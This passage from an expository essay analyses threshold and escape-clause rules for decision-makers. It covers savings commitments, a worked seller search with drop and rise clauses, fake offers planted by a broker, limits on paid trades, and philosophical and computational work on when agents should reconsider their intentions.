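A minimum savings level makes no exception for real emergencies. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2018) let the rule-maker pay to check whether the need is real. If the cost of checking is low enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The decision-maker may choose any action below the threshold. To go beyond it, they must request a check, and they then get the action that is efficient given the facts.

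In the savings example, a person with an urgency of 1.5 would request a check and save 40 instead of the minimum of 44.4. They would like to save only 34.8, but still prefer 40 to 44.4. A person with an urgency of 1.1 would not request one, because a check would show that they ought to save 47.6. As long as the minimum stays at 44.4, only people with an urgency above 1.25 gain from a check, so the earlier self does not have to pay for one in most cases.

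When checking is expensive, the rule-maker may do better to require it only for intermediate actions and allow both lower and higher ones without it, even though the highest actions look the most suspicious. As the example with two widely spaced plans suggests, somebody with a moderate need may not want to go as far as the highest action, so the gap between the unchecked actions partly replaces a check.

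This more complicated rule requires the rule-maker to commit to outcomes that are inefficient once it has decided whether to check and seen the result. Halac and Yared find that without this commitment, a threshold with an escape clause is best, whatever checking costs.

*The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality* (Li and Libgober, 2026) extends the problem to a search. A chief executive looks for a company to buy and learns whether each candidate is good. The board wants to buy only a good company, but the chief executive wants to buy one whether or not it is good. If checking is cheap and there is plenty of time, the board should accept only good candidates until a deadline, checking some of the chief executive's claims at random and ending the search without a purchase if it catches a lie. After the deadline, it should accept any candidate.

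The board can check less often as the deadline approaches. Suppose one candidate in five is good and each period of delay reduces the value of a purchase by 10 per cent. One period before the deadline, a chief executive with a bad candidate can wait for a guaranteed purchase worth 0.9 times as much as one made now, so a 10 per cent chance of a check is enough to deter a lie. Two periods before, waiting is worth only 0.83, so the board needs to check 17 per cent of claims. Three periods before, it needs to check 22 per cent.

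If checking is expensive, the board should begin with a phase in which it never checks but randomly turns down some candidates that the chief executive calls good. If the search is short and buying a bad candidate is worse than buying nothing, the board may instead have to check more over time. When Li and Libgober weaken the assumption that the board can commit to its plan, the probabilities change, but the board still needs to check less as the chief executive has more to lose.

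Some escape clauses work without any check on their use. Tangerås and Gick (2023), in *Contracting with endogenously incomplete commitment*, give the example of Sweden, where the regulator caps an electricity network's revenue for a period but may change the cap early, at the firm's request, if circumstances warrant a substantial increase or for "other valid reasons". In their model, a firm that invokes the clause cancels the old contract and gets a new offer. The firm sometimes understates its costs, because a regulator that knew them exactly would leave it no profit. However broad the clause is, the regulator makes at most two different new offers. The clause can still be worthwhile when the regulator could otherwise offer only one contract to every firm.

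### From savings to aspiration thresholds

An aspiration threshold can have a minimum too. A seller who tends to become impatient could decide never to accept less than 63, but leave its later self free to hold out for more. The later self will know more about the market, as the person in the savings model knows more about their needs. An escape clause could allow a lower minimum if an independent valuation showed that the market was poor.

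The analogy fails in several ways. Temptation in the savings model always pushes towards spending, so a limit on one side is enough, but a trader can push a threshold in either direction. In the 90/120 loop, a minimum threshold of 90 would not prevent any of the trades, because both thresholds satisfy it. The savings model has no series of exchanges, so such a loop could not occur in it.

The later self in the savings model also knows its own needs for certain, while a seller has only evidence about the market, which someone else may have produced. Halac and Yared's rule-maker checks whether the decision-maker is telling the truth. A seller has to check whether the evidence is reliable, even if its later self is honest.

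### Two clauses for a seller

The seller in the three markets shows how much a few clauses can recover. It pays 2 for each offer, cannot return to one it has refused, and considers it equally likely that the highest possible offer M is 81, 100 or 400. With its threshold fixed at 80, it averages 78.7. Now suppose it adds two escape clauses:

- **Drop clause:** after ten offers in a row below 80, the threshold falls to 63.
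- **Rise clause:** after any offer above 100, the threshold rises to 360 and applies to that offer as well.

Ten low offers are good evidence of the poorest market, where M is 81. The chance that all ten fall below 80 is (80/81)<sup>10</sup>, or 88.3 per cent, in that market, but only 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 10.7 per cent, if M is 100, and about one in ten million if M is 400. The exact amounts do not matter, because every offer below 80 is 100/81 times as likely when M is 81 as when M is 100, which makes ten of them about 8.2 times as likely. After ten such offers, the seller should therefore put the probability that M is 81 at about 89 per cent.

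To find the value of the drop clause, compare the seller's position after ten failures with and without it. Without the clause, the seller faces the same search again with a threshold of 80. With it, the threshold is 63. The clause therefore adds:

(chance of ten failures) × (value of threshold 63 − value of threshold 80)

If M is 81, a threshold of 63 is worth 63 and a threshold of 80 is worth −81.5, so the clause raises the seller's average by 0.883 × 144.5, or about 127.6, from −81.5 to 46.1. If M is 100, the thresholds are worth 76.1 and 80, so the clause lowers the average by 0.107 × 3.9, or about 0.4, to 79.6.

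The rise clause matters only if M is 400. The first offer then leads to one of four results:

| First offer | Chance | What the seller does | Average value, before the cost of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 20% | Refuses and starts again | W |
| 80 to 100 | 5% | Accepts | 90 |
| 100 to 360 | 65% | Refuses and holds out for 360 | 360 |
| Above 360 | 10% | Accepts | 380 |

Here W is the value of the whole search. Ten failures are so unlikely in this market that the drop clause makes no visible difference, so:

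W = −2 + 0.2W + 0.05 × 90 + 0.65 × 360 + 0.1 × 380

This gives 0.8W = 274.5, so W is about 343.1, compared with 237.5 for the fixed threshold. Over the three markets, the seller with both clauses averages (46.1 + 79.6 + 343.1)/3 ≈ 156.3. The best fixed threshold, about 70, averages 123.9, and a seller who knew M from the start would average 167.7. The two clauses therefore recover about 32 of the 44 that separate the best fixed threshold from knowing M.

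Neither clause helps the seller if M is only 60, since no offer would reach even 63. A deadline after which the seller accepts any offer, like the one in Li and Libgober's model, would end that search.

### A cap on paid trades

Each revision gives a trader another chance to sell the agent something it has already given up, but a limit on revisions also limits how often this can happen. Suppose there are *n* options, counting the one the agent starts with, and the agent may revise its threshold at most *k* times. Then:

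number of paid trades ≤ (*k* + 1)(*n* − 1)

The proof applies the earlier argument about fixed reference points once for each threshold. While the threshold stays the same, the agent never pays to return to an option it has already held. It can therefore hold each of the *n* options at most once, which allows at most *n* − 1 paid trades. The *k* revisions divide the series of trades into at most *k* + 1 stretches, each with a fixed threshold.

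With three bundles and one revision, the trader can collect at most four fees. The trader can reach this maximum if the revision reverses the agent's ranking, because the agent first pays to move from x to y and from y to z, and then pays to go back through y to x. The 90/120 loop had two options and ten revisions, and the trader collected eleven fees, the maximum for that case.

If a trader can also change the agent's beliefs about a gamble, each change of belief counts as a revision. The cap limits the number of trades but not the size of the fees, so an agent that wants to limit how much money it loses also needs a maximum fee. The cap also does not cover payments to prevent a revision, such as the fee that the agent with foresight paid the trader to leave before telling the next story.

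### One-way, limited and scheduled revision

An agent can limit the direction, number or timing of revisions. The table shows several such rules applied to the seller, with the fixed threshold of 80 for comparison.

| Rule | M = 81 | M = 100 | M = 400 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 80 | −81.5 | 80.0 | 237.5 | 78.7 |
| Start at 80, drop clause only | 46.1 | 79.6 | 237.5 | 121.1 |
| Start at 80, rise clause only | −81.5 | 80.0 | 343.1 | 113.9 |
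| Start at 80, both clauses | 46.1 | 79.6 | 343.1 | 156.3 |
| Start at 70, rise clause only | 60.8 | 78.3 | 335.0 | 158.0 |
| Refuse the first offer, then use 360 if it was above 100 and otherwise 70 | 58.8 | 76.3 | 326.1 | 153.8 |
| Use 360 for eleven offers, then 70 | 38.8 | 56.3 | 320.0 | 138.4 |

One-way revision allows the threshold to rise but never fall, or the reverse. Here, a seller that starts at 70 with only the rise clause averages slightly more than one that starts at 80 with both clauses. A threshold of 80 is a poor starting point when M may be 81, and the seller usually spends 20 on search before the drop clause lowers it.

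A threshold that can only rise also stops the 90/120 loop from repeating, though it can still allow one cycle. Suppose the agent has a sure 100 and its threshold rises from 90 to 120. It pays 1 to swap the 100 for the gamble between 140 and 50. If the threshold then rises to 200, neither option can reach it, and the tie-breaker favours the option with the higher average payout. The agent therefore pays another 1 to swap back, leaving it with a sure 98. No further rise will make it buy the gamble again, so the trader collects only two fees.

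One-way revision prevents the agent from undoing a mistake. A seller that has raised its threshold to 360 because of one misleading offer is not allowed to lower it.

A limit on the number of revisions allows corrections in both directions, and the formula gives the maximum number of trades a trader can get from those revisions. But the trader may have no revisions left when it needs one. For example, if a seller may revise its threshold only once and ten bids from a buyer's friends trigger the drop clause, the seller cannot raise the threshold when a genuine offer of 300 arrives.

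An agent can also penalize itself for each revision instead of setting a maximum number. Banks similarly let customers withdraw fixed-term deposits early for a penalty. Ambrus and Egorov show in *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, using the savings model of Amador and colleagues, that such a penalty can be part of the best contract, even though it wastes money from the earlier self's point of view. They note that many people withdraw early, largely because they suddenly need cash. A penalty for revising a threshold would discourage revisions for small reasons without anyone having to verify the evidence. It would protect the agent less well against a persuasive story, because an agent that believes the story will think the revision is worth the penalty.

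Scheduled reviews allow revision only at fixed points. The agent can ignore everything it hears in between, but the review has to come at the right time. If the seller reviews its threshold only after ten offers, it gains almost nothing in the richest market, because with a threshold of 80 it accepts four out of five offers there and has nearly always sold by then. If the seller moves to 63, such a review can do no more than the drop clause, so the average is 121.1. A review after the first offer raises the average to 153.8, even though the seller has to refuse that offer whatever it is.

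The last rule in the table sets both the dates and the numbers in advance. The seller holds out for 360 at first and falls back to 70 if eleven offers fail. The size of an offer never changes the schedule, so nobody can raise the threshold by inventing a high bid. The seller averages about 18 less than with both clauses, but 14 more than with the best fixed threshold.

Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, report that 80 countries had fiscal rules in 2009, up from 7 in 1990. Governments often review these budget rules on a schedule. A typical rule restricts spending in the current year, but the government can change it for the next. If the need for spending in one year doesn't help predict the need in the next, the government loses nothing by choosing its rule again each year, because it would choose the same rule as it would have at the start.

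If needs persist from year to year, the best long-term plan instead sets rules that are too lax next year for a government that spends heavily this year. Lax rules do more harm when needs are low, and a government whose needs are low now can expect them to stay low. The prospect of lax rules therefore deters it from exaggerating its needs, while a government with high needs has less to fear. But when next year comes, the government would rather choose a sensible rule, so reviewing the rules each year undermines the plan.

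The seller's market is as persistent as possible, since M never changes. But a seller with stable preferences does not need to threaten its later self, because that self would still agree with the original plan at each review.

### A planted offer

A broker can exploit the rise clause by inventing an offer. Suppose M is 100 and the broker collects the 2 that the seller pays for each offer. The broker invents a bid of 150. Under the rise clause, the seller concludes that M is 400, refuses the 150 and holds out for 360. No real offer will exceed 100, so the seller keeps paying the broker 2 per offer indefinitely.

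The broker never has to produce the 150, because the rule requires the seller to refuse it. The cap on paid trades doesn't protect the seller either, because the seller has revised its threshold only once and has exchanged nothing. Its losses come entirely from the cost of searching. If the seller assigns any positive probability to such a broker, the expected value of the rise clause is minus infinity, so the average of 156.3 applies only to honest offers.

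Planted evidence does less damage under the drop clause. Suppose ten fake low bids lower the threshold from 80 to 63, and a friend of the broker then buys at 63. The seller has spent 20 on the fake bids and 2 on the friend's, so it ends up with 41, which is 39 less than it could have expected from an honest search with M at 100.

*Delegation with Costly Inspection (2025)* describes the general problem that an agent may misreport a proposal's value to get it accepted if it knows that the person it works for will trust its reports. The broker here misreports an offer to get it refused, but the remedy is still for the seller to verify the evidence before acting on it.

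If M is 400 and false claims are rare, the rise clause is worth having as long as a check costs less than about 130. The clause adds about 105.6 to the result, and about 81 per cent of searches in that market reach an offer between 100 and 360, which the seller would need to verify. The seller accepts anything higher without checking. Some offers below 360 are still not worth checking. If a check costs 30 and somebody offers 340, the seller should accept, because searching on would bring in at most 360 on average, which is only 20 more.

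The check has to cover the market as well as the bidder. A bidder who knows the seller's rule can safely deposit 150 with a notary, because the seller will refuse the offer and the bidder will get the money back. Independent records of past sales would be better evidence that prices in the market go up to 400.

The seller can also use later offers to check whether a rise in the threshold was justified. If M is 400, three offers in four are above 100, so the chance of five in a row at or below 100 is only one in 1,024. The seller could add a third clause that returns the threshold to 80 if this happens after a rise. The clause would cost the seller about 0.1 on average in the richest market, and would limit the loss from one planted offer to 12, the cost of that offer and five more. The seller should also allow itself only one rise, because otherwise the broker could plant another 150 after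 every return to 80.

This works only if some of the later offers come from people the broker does not control. A broker who arranges every offer can invent one above 100 among the next five, and the seller will take it as confirmation.

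## When an agent should reconsider its threshold

The seller's two escape clauses do not cover every case. If the first offer is 90, neither clause applies and the seller accepts. But an offer of 90 is impossible if M is 81, and four times as likely if M is 100 as if M is 400, so the seller should now put the probability that M is 400 at 20 per cent. If it refuses the 90 and keeps searching with the same two clauses, it can expect 0.8 × 79.6 + 0.2 × 343.1, or about 132.

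The seller could add a clause for this case, but it would have to count such offers, because refusing is still worth about 95 after a second offer of about 90 but only about 84 after a third. Since no practical list of clauses can anticipate everything, the agent also needs a policy on when to reconsider the threshold itself.

### Why plans should resist reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that intentions are useful partly because people do not keep reopening them. Thinking takes time and effort, and *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketches an agent whose plans limit how much further reasoning it has to do. A seller that has set its threshold at 80 only has to compare each offer with 80. If it recalculated the threshold after every offer, having one would save no effort.

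Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when that would change its decision, but it usually can't know this without reconsidering, so it has to rely on rough estimates. If recalculating lowers the agent's payoff by 5 and has a one-in-twenty chance of changing the decision, it is worth doing only if a change would raise the payoff by at least 100 on average.

Stability also helps an agent that cannot rank its options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. If obeying God and saving Isaac are too different to compare, Abraham can defend both setting out for the mountain and turning back when he gets there. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son. A seller torn between a quick sale and a high price can go wrong in the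 same way, by refusing decent offers for a month and then taking a poor one. Bratman's planner would choose one aim and keep to it unless a problem with the plan came up.

### How much commitment pays in Tileworld

Computer scientists have measured the value of commitment in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent carries tiles to holes while objects appear and disappear. In *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way to control an agent's reasoning to depend on its environment. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version to compare "bold" agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that commitment can be an effective strategy.

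Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the comparison in a more complicated Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and scored more for filling a hole with a tile of the same shape. Committed agents ignored new options that conflicted with their current plan, unless an option looked important enough to trigger an override set in advance. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of each combination, for a total of 7,854. Each trial lasted 80,000 time steps, and an agent took one time step to move one square.

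The most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every rate of change. For some of these rates, the table gives the *t* statistic, which compares the difference in average scores with the random variation between trials. A value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Rate of change | *t* statistic |
|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 |
| 5 | 3.15 |
| 10 | 5.73 |
| 20 | 7.00 |
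| 40 | 3.16 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 |

The advantage also grew at first and then shrank. In a slow world, the agent has few new options and enough time to consider them, so it saves little by ignoring them. As the world speeds up, the time saved becomes more valuable, but the agent also loses more when it ignores a good opportunity. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly all their tasks. Pollack also found that increasing commitment stopped helping above a certain level, and reducing it stopped doing further harm below a certain level.

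These results support Bratman's point that thinking takes time and effort. The Tileworld agent benefits from commitment mainly because holes disappear while it deliberates, so the results apply less to a seller that can take a day to think without losing an offer. Tileworld also doesn't include anyone who tries to change the agent's mind.

### Resolutions and judgement shift

Reconsidering can also lead to a worse decision. The philosopher Richard Holton has studied resolutions, which are intentions meant partly to defeat inclinations the person expects to have later. An example is deciding to work this evening when one knows that other things will be more tempting by then. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* points out that deciding to make pizza instead of pasta is an intention but not a resolution. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton 2003) defines weakness of will as unreasonably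 revising a resolution because of the inclinations it was supposed to defeat.

Temptation often changes not only what people want but also what they think best, which Holton calls judgement shift. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) describes his explanation of one way this happens. People foresee that they will give in, and they are uncomfortable expecting to do something they think is wrong. They can remove the discomfort by deciding that it isn't wrong after all.

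If temptation has changed a person's judgement, keeping a resolution seems to require acting against what they now think best. In *Rational Resolve* (2004), Holton answers that a resolute person does not reopen the question, so their judgement never changes. In a lecture handout, *Strength of Will* (2009), he distinguishes this from the irrational case in which a person reconsiders, concludes that they ought to revise the resolution, and then refuses to do so.

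The handout also gives an example of an intention that is sensible to leave unreconsidered. A captain is under attack from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. With enough time, the captain could calculate the attacker's exact position and fire a single missile. But more attacks are coming, so the captain decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc at the best moment and turns to other things. Reconsidering when that moment comes might well produce a plan that uses fewer missiles, but it would use up the time the barrage was meant to save.

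Holton doesn't think people should keep every resolution. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, may be desperately thirsty after one. Continuing would be stubborn, because the reason for the resolution was trivial and the thirst is a good reason to stop. A seller that set its threshold at 80 because that is a round number has a similarly weak reason to hold out when it urgently needs the money.

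Bratman and Holton largely agree about ordinary intentions. According to Ginet's review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, both ask whether the person is following habits of reconsideration that work well in the long run. Holton also applies this test to resolutions, even when the person has learned nothing new, and defends a habit of not reconsidering without new information. Bratman thinks this gives the wrong answer in cases like Kavka's toxin puzzle, where the person already has the money and drinking the toxin would only make them ill. But he conjectures that designers of AI planners with limited resources may be able to rely on the long-run value of habits without making an exception for such cases.

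Ginet suggests separating the toxin case from ordinary temptation by asking how people view a possible change of mind when they form the resolution. Someone resolving to work this evening expects that any later preference for the pub will be a mistake, while someone resolving to drink the toxin expects that a later refusal will be right. An agent can apply the same test when it sets a threshold. If it chooses 90 and knows that a sales talk will make it want 120, it expects that change to be a mistake, but it doesn't expect the same of lowering the threshold after a reliable market report.

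However, a resolution may itself give way to temptation. Holton takes a resolution to be two intentions, one to do something and another not to reconsider doing it. Liberman objects that the second is as open to temptation as the first. Suppose the sales talk gives the agent an apparent reason to buy the gamble, and the agent can rationally buy it only by dropping its threshold of 90. The agent will then seem to have an equally strong reason to drop the threshold, and also to drop the intention that protects it. Liberman proposes replacing the second intention with a desire to keep the first, and argues that a desire can block temptation where an intention cannot.

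Holton would reply that people keep resolutions through willpower and ingrained habit rather than by weighing reasons. He notes that someone who stops to decide whether to reconsider is already reconsidering. The defence therefore depends on the agent having such habits, which a new agent, or one facing an unfamiliar temptation, may lack.

### "The goal is impossible"

Suppose a seller with a threshold of 80 has rejected ten offers in a row and now believes that 80 is impossible. If it did not know M at the start, the offers are new information. As the drop clause assumes, they make it about 89 per cent likely that M is 81, and the seller should lower its threshold.

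But suppose the seller knew from reliable records that M is 100. It then learns nothing from the ten offers about the next one, which still has one chance in five of reaching 80. The seller could have worked out beforehand that about 11 per cent of searches begin with ten offers below 80, and that 80 was the best threshold even so. It has probably changed its mind because it is tired of paying for offers. The threshold was meant to guard against this kind of change, although the seller would give the same explanation for its decision in both cases.

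According to Holton, someone who becomes convinced that a resolution rested on a false premise does not show weakness of will by revising it, even if the conviction is unreasonable. This does not apply if the conviction is only a rationalisation prompted by the desires the resolution was meant to defeat. An agent who concludes that no offer will ever reach 80 could be making an honest mistake about the market or finding an excuse to stop.

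The seller can tell the two apart by asking what it would have planned at the start if it had known that the first ten offers would fail. A seller that knew M was 100 would have planned to continue, while one that was unsure of M would have planned to lower its threshold. But a tired seller may not answer honestly, and asking the question already reopens the matter. The seller would be safer writing the answer down beforehand, or leaving the question to someone who sees the offers but doesn't share its impatience.

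### Impossible and achieved in formal theories

Computer scientists who design planning agents have tried to state exactly when an agent may give up a goal. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), define a persistent goal as something the agent believes is not yet true and wants to become true later. The agent keeps the goal at least until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never will.

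Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, give the agent a set of worlds it considers possible, each with a branching future. The agent believes something only if it is true in all of these worlds. A goal is an option in a world if at least one branch leads to it. They define three kinds of commitment:

- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded.
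- A single-minded agent also gives up if it no longer believes that success is an option.
- An open-minded agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded or no longer has the goal.

The rule for a single-minded agent can be written as:

intend(G) until [believe(G achieved) or not believe(G is an option)]

The table applies these definitions to a seller who intends to sell for at least 80.

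| Type of commitment | Learns that no offer can exceed 60 | Starts to think that offers might never exceed 60 | Prefers a different goal after a sales talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | Gives up | Continues | Continues |
| Blind | Cannot accept this | Cannot accept this | Continues |
| Single-minded | Gives up | Gives up | Continues |
| Open-minded | Gives up | Gives up | Gives up |

The second column shows how a persistent goal differs from single-minded commitment. A seller that is unsure whether M is 60 or 100 keeps its persistent goal of getting 80, because it does not believe that it will never get 80. A single-minded seller with the same uncertainty gives up, because it does not believe that 80 is an option when no branch leads to 80 in one of the worlds it considers possible. It gives up even if it thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that M is 60.

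In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent can intend only what it believes it can achieve, so a blindly committed seller must keep believing that 80 is achievable whatever it sees. Another of their axioms says that the agent eventually drops every intention. A blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so they can prove that it will eventually believe it has. If no offer can exceed 60, the seller must end up wrongly believing that it has sold for 80. A real agent would be more likely to search forever, which the axiom rules out.

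None of these definitions makes an exception for a goal that is nearly impossible. The agent that gave up a sure 100 for a 1 per cent chance of reaching its threshold of 120 keeps its persistent goal, because it does not believe that it will never reach 120.

Rao and Georgeff's logic doesn't help, because it has no probabilities, so a single-minded agent treats a 1 per cent chance of winning the same as a 99 per cent chance. If a win and a loss are two branches of the same world, one winning branch is enough to make 120 an option, however unlikely the win. If they are two separate worlds, as Rao and Georgeff suggest for the chance events in a decision tree, the losing world is enough to stop the agent from believing that 120 is an option, even if the chance of winning is 99 per cent.

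The other condition, success, causes trouble when the goal is too easy. If M is 400, the seller will probably believe after the first offer that it has achieved its goal, and the definitions don't depend on whether it could have had 360. The seller in the opening example stops for the same reason when it gets an offer of 90, although refusing would be worth about 132.

Cohen and Levesque also allow what Rao and Georgeff call a relativised commitment, which the agent may drop if some specified condition holds. The seller could commit to 80 only while 80 is the threshold with the best expected result after search costs. That would let it abandon a nearly impossible threshold and refuse the 90. But it would have to recalculate the best threshold to check the condition, and a stable intention was supposed to save that work. As a compromise, the seller could use an override like the one in Pollack's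 agents and recalculate only after a long run of failures or an early offer well above 80.

Rao and Georgeff mention an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means to them. A seller with an instrumental threshold needs almost the reverse, a fixed end and a threshold that evidence can change. The trader with the two stories can exploit an open-minded seller, whose end can change for any reason.

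### Keeping the goal variable but changing the level

Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch (2012) separated these two kinds of change in an experiment reported in *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited*. They asked 63 people to manage a simulated monopoly for 50 periods and earn as much total profit as possible. Participants didn't know the size of the effects, but they knew which factors affected which others and where there were delays. For example, a company that neglects quality may make a high profit now and lose customers later.

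Participants chose one or more goal variables to control, such as current profit, product quality or brand awareness, and set an aspiration level, or threshold, for each. They could change the variables and the levels at any time. In a lecture on the experiment, *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (2011), Selten explains that participants received correct feedback from the computer on whether their levels were feasible and whether they could improve on them. A participant who gave up an infeasible level was therefore responding to real information and didn't need to rationalise.

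People who stuck to their goal variables tended to earn more. Their aspiration levels did change, largely as Selten's theory predicted:

- If the levels were feasible and could be improved, participants usually raised exactly one of them.
- If the levels were not feasible, they usually lowered exactly one.
- If the levels were feasible and could not be improved, they usually carried out the plan and moved on to the next period.

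The experiment gives no support to fixing a threshold, because a participant who kept profit and quality as goal variables for all 50 periods would count as persistent even if they repeatedly changed the level of each one.

The correlation also doesn't show that persistence caused the higher profits. Participants who understood the market could have chosen suitable variables early, which would have given them higher profits and less reason to switch. Selten and colleagues found that participants who more often chose goal variables that reflected how the market worked also earned more. The best participant did so in every period and earned more than 94 per cent of the maximum possible profit. Low profits could also have caused the switching, since people who are losing money have a good reason to try something else.

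In Tileworld, by contrast, Pollack set each agent's degree of commitment, so the differences in score must be due to commitment. A comparable test with people would require randomly chosen participants to keep their first goal variables. This requirement might well lower the profits of those who started with the wrong ones.

Selten also describes an experiment that did compare two conditions, though it did not vary persistence. Participants ran a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. They could learn from experience how many investments failed in normal periods, but learned nothing about a crisis until one happened. Some participants had to set goals, which could include the highest failure rate the institution should be able to survive. The others only decided how much to invest and borrow.

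The participants without goals took more and more risk as quiet periods went by, while those with goals kept their risk steadier. Selten explains this by saying that people who have to state a goal for surviving a crisis notice that they have learned nothing about crises from the quiet periods.
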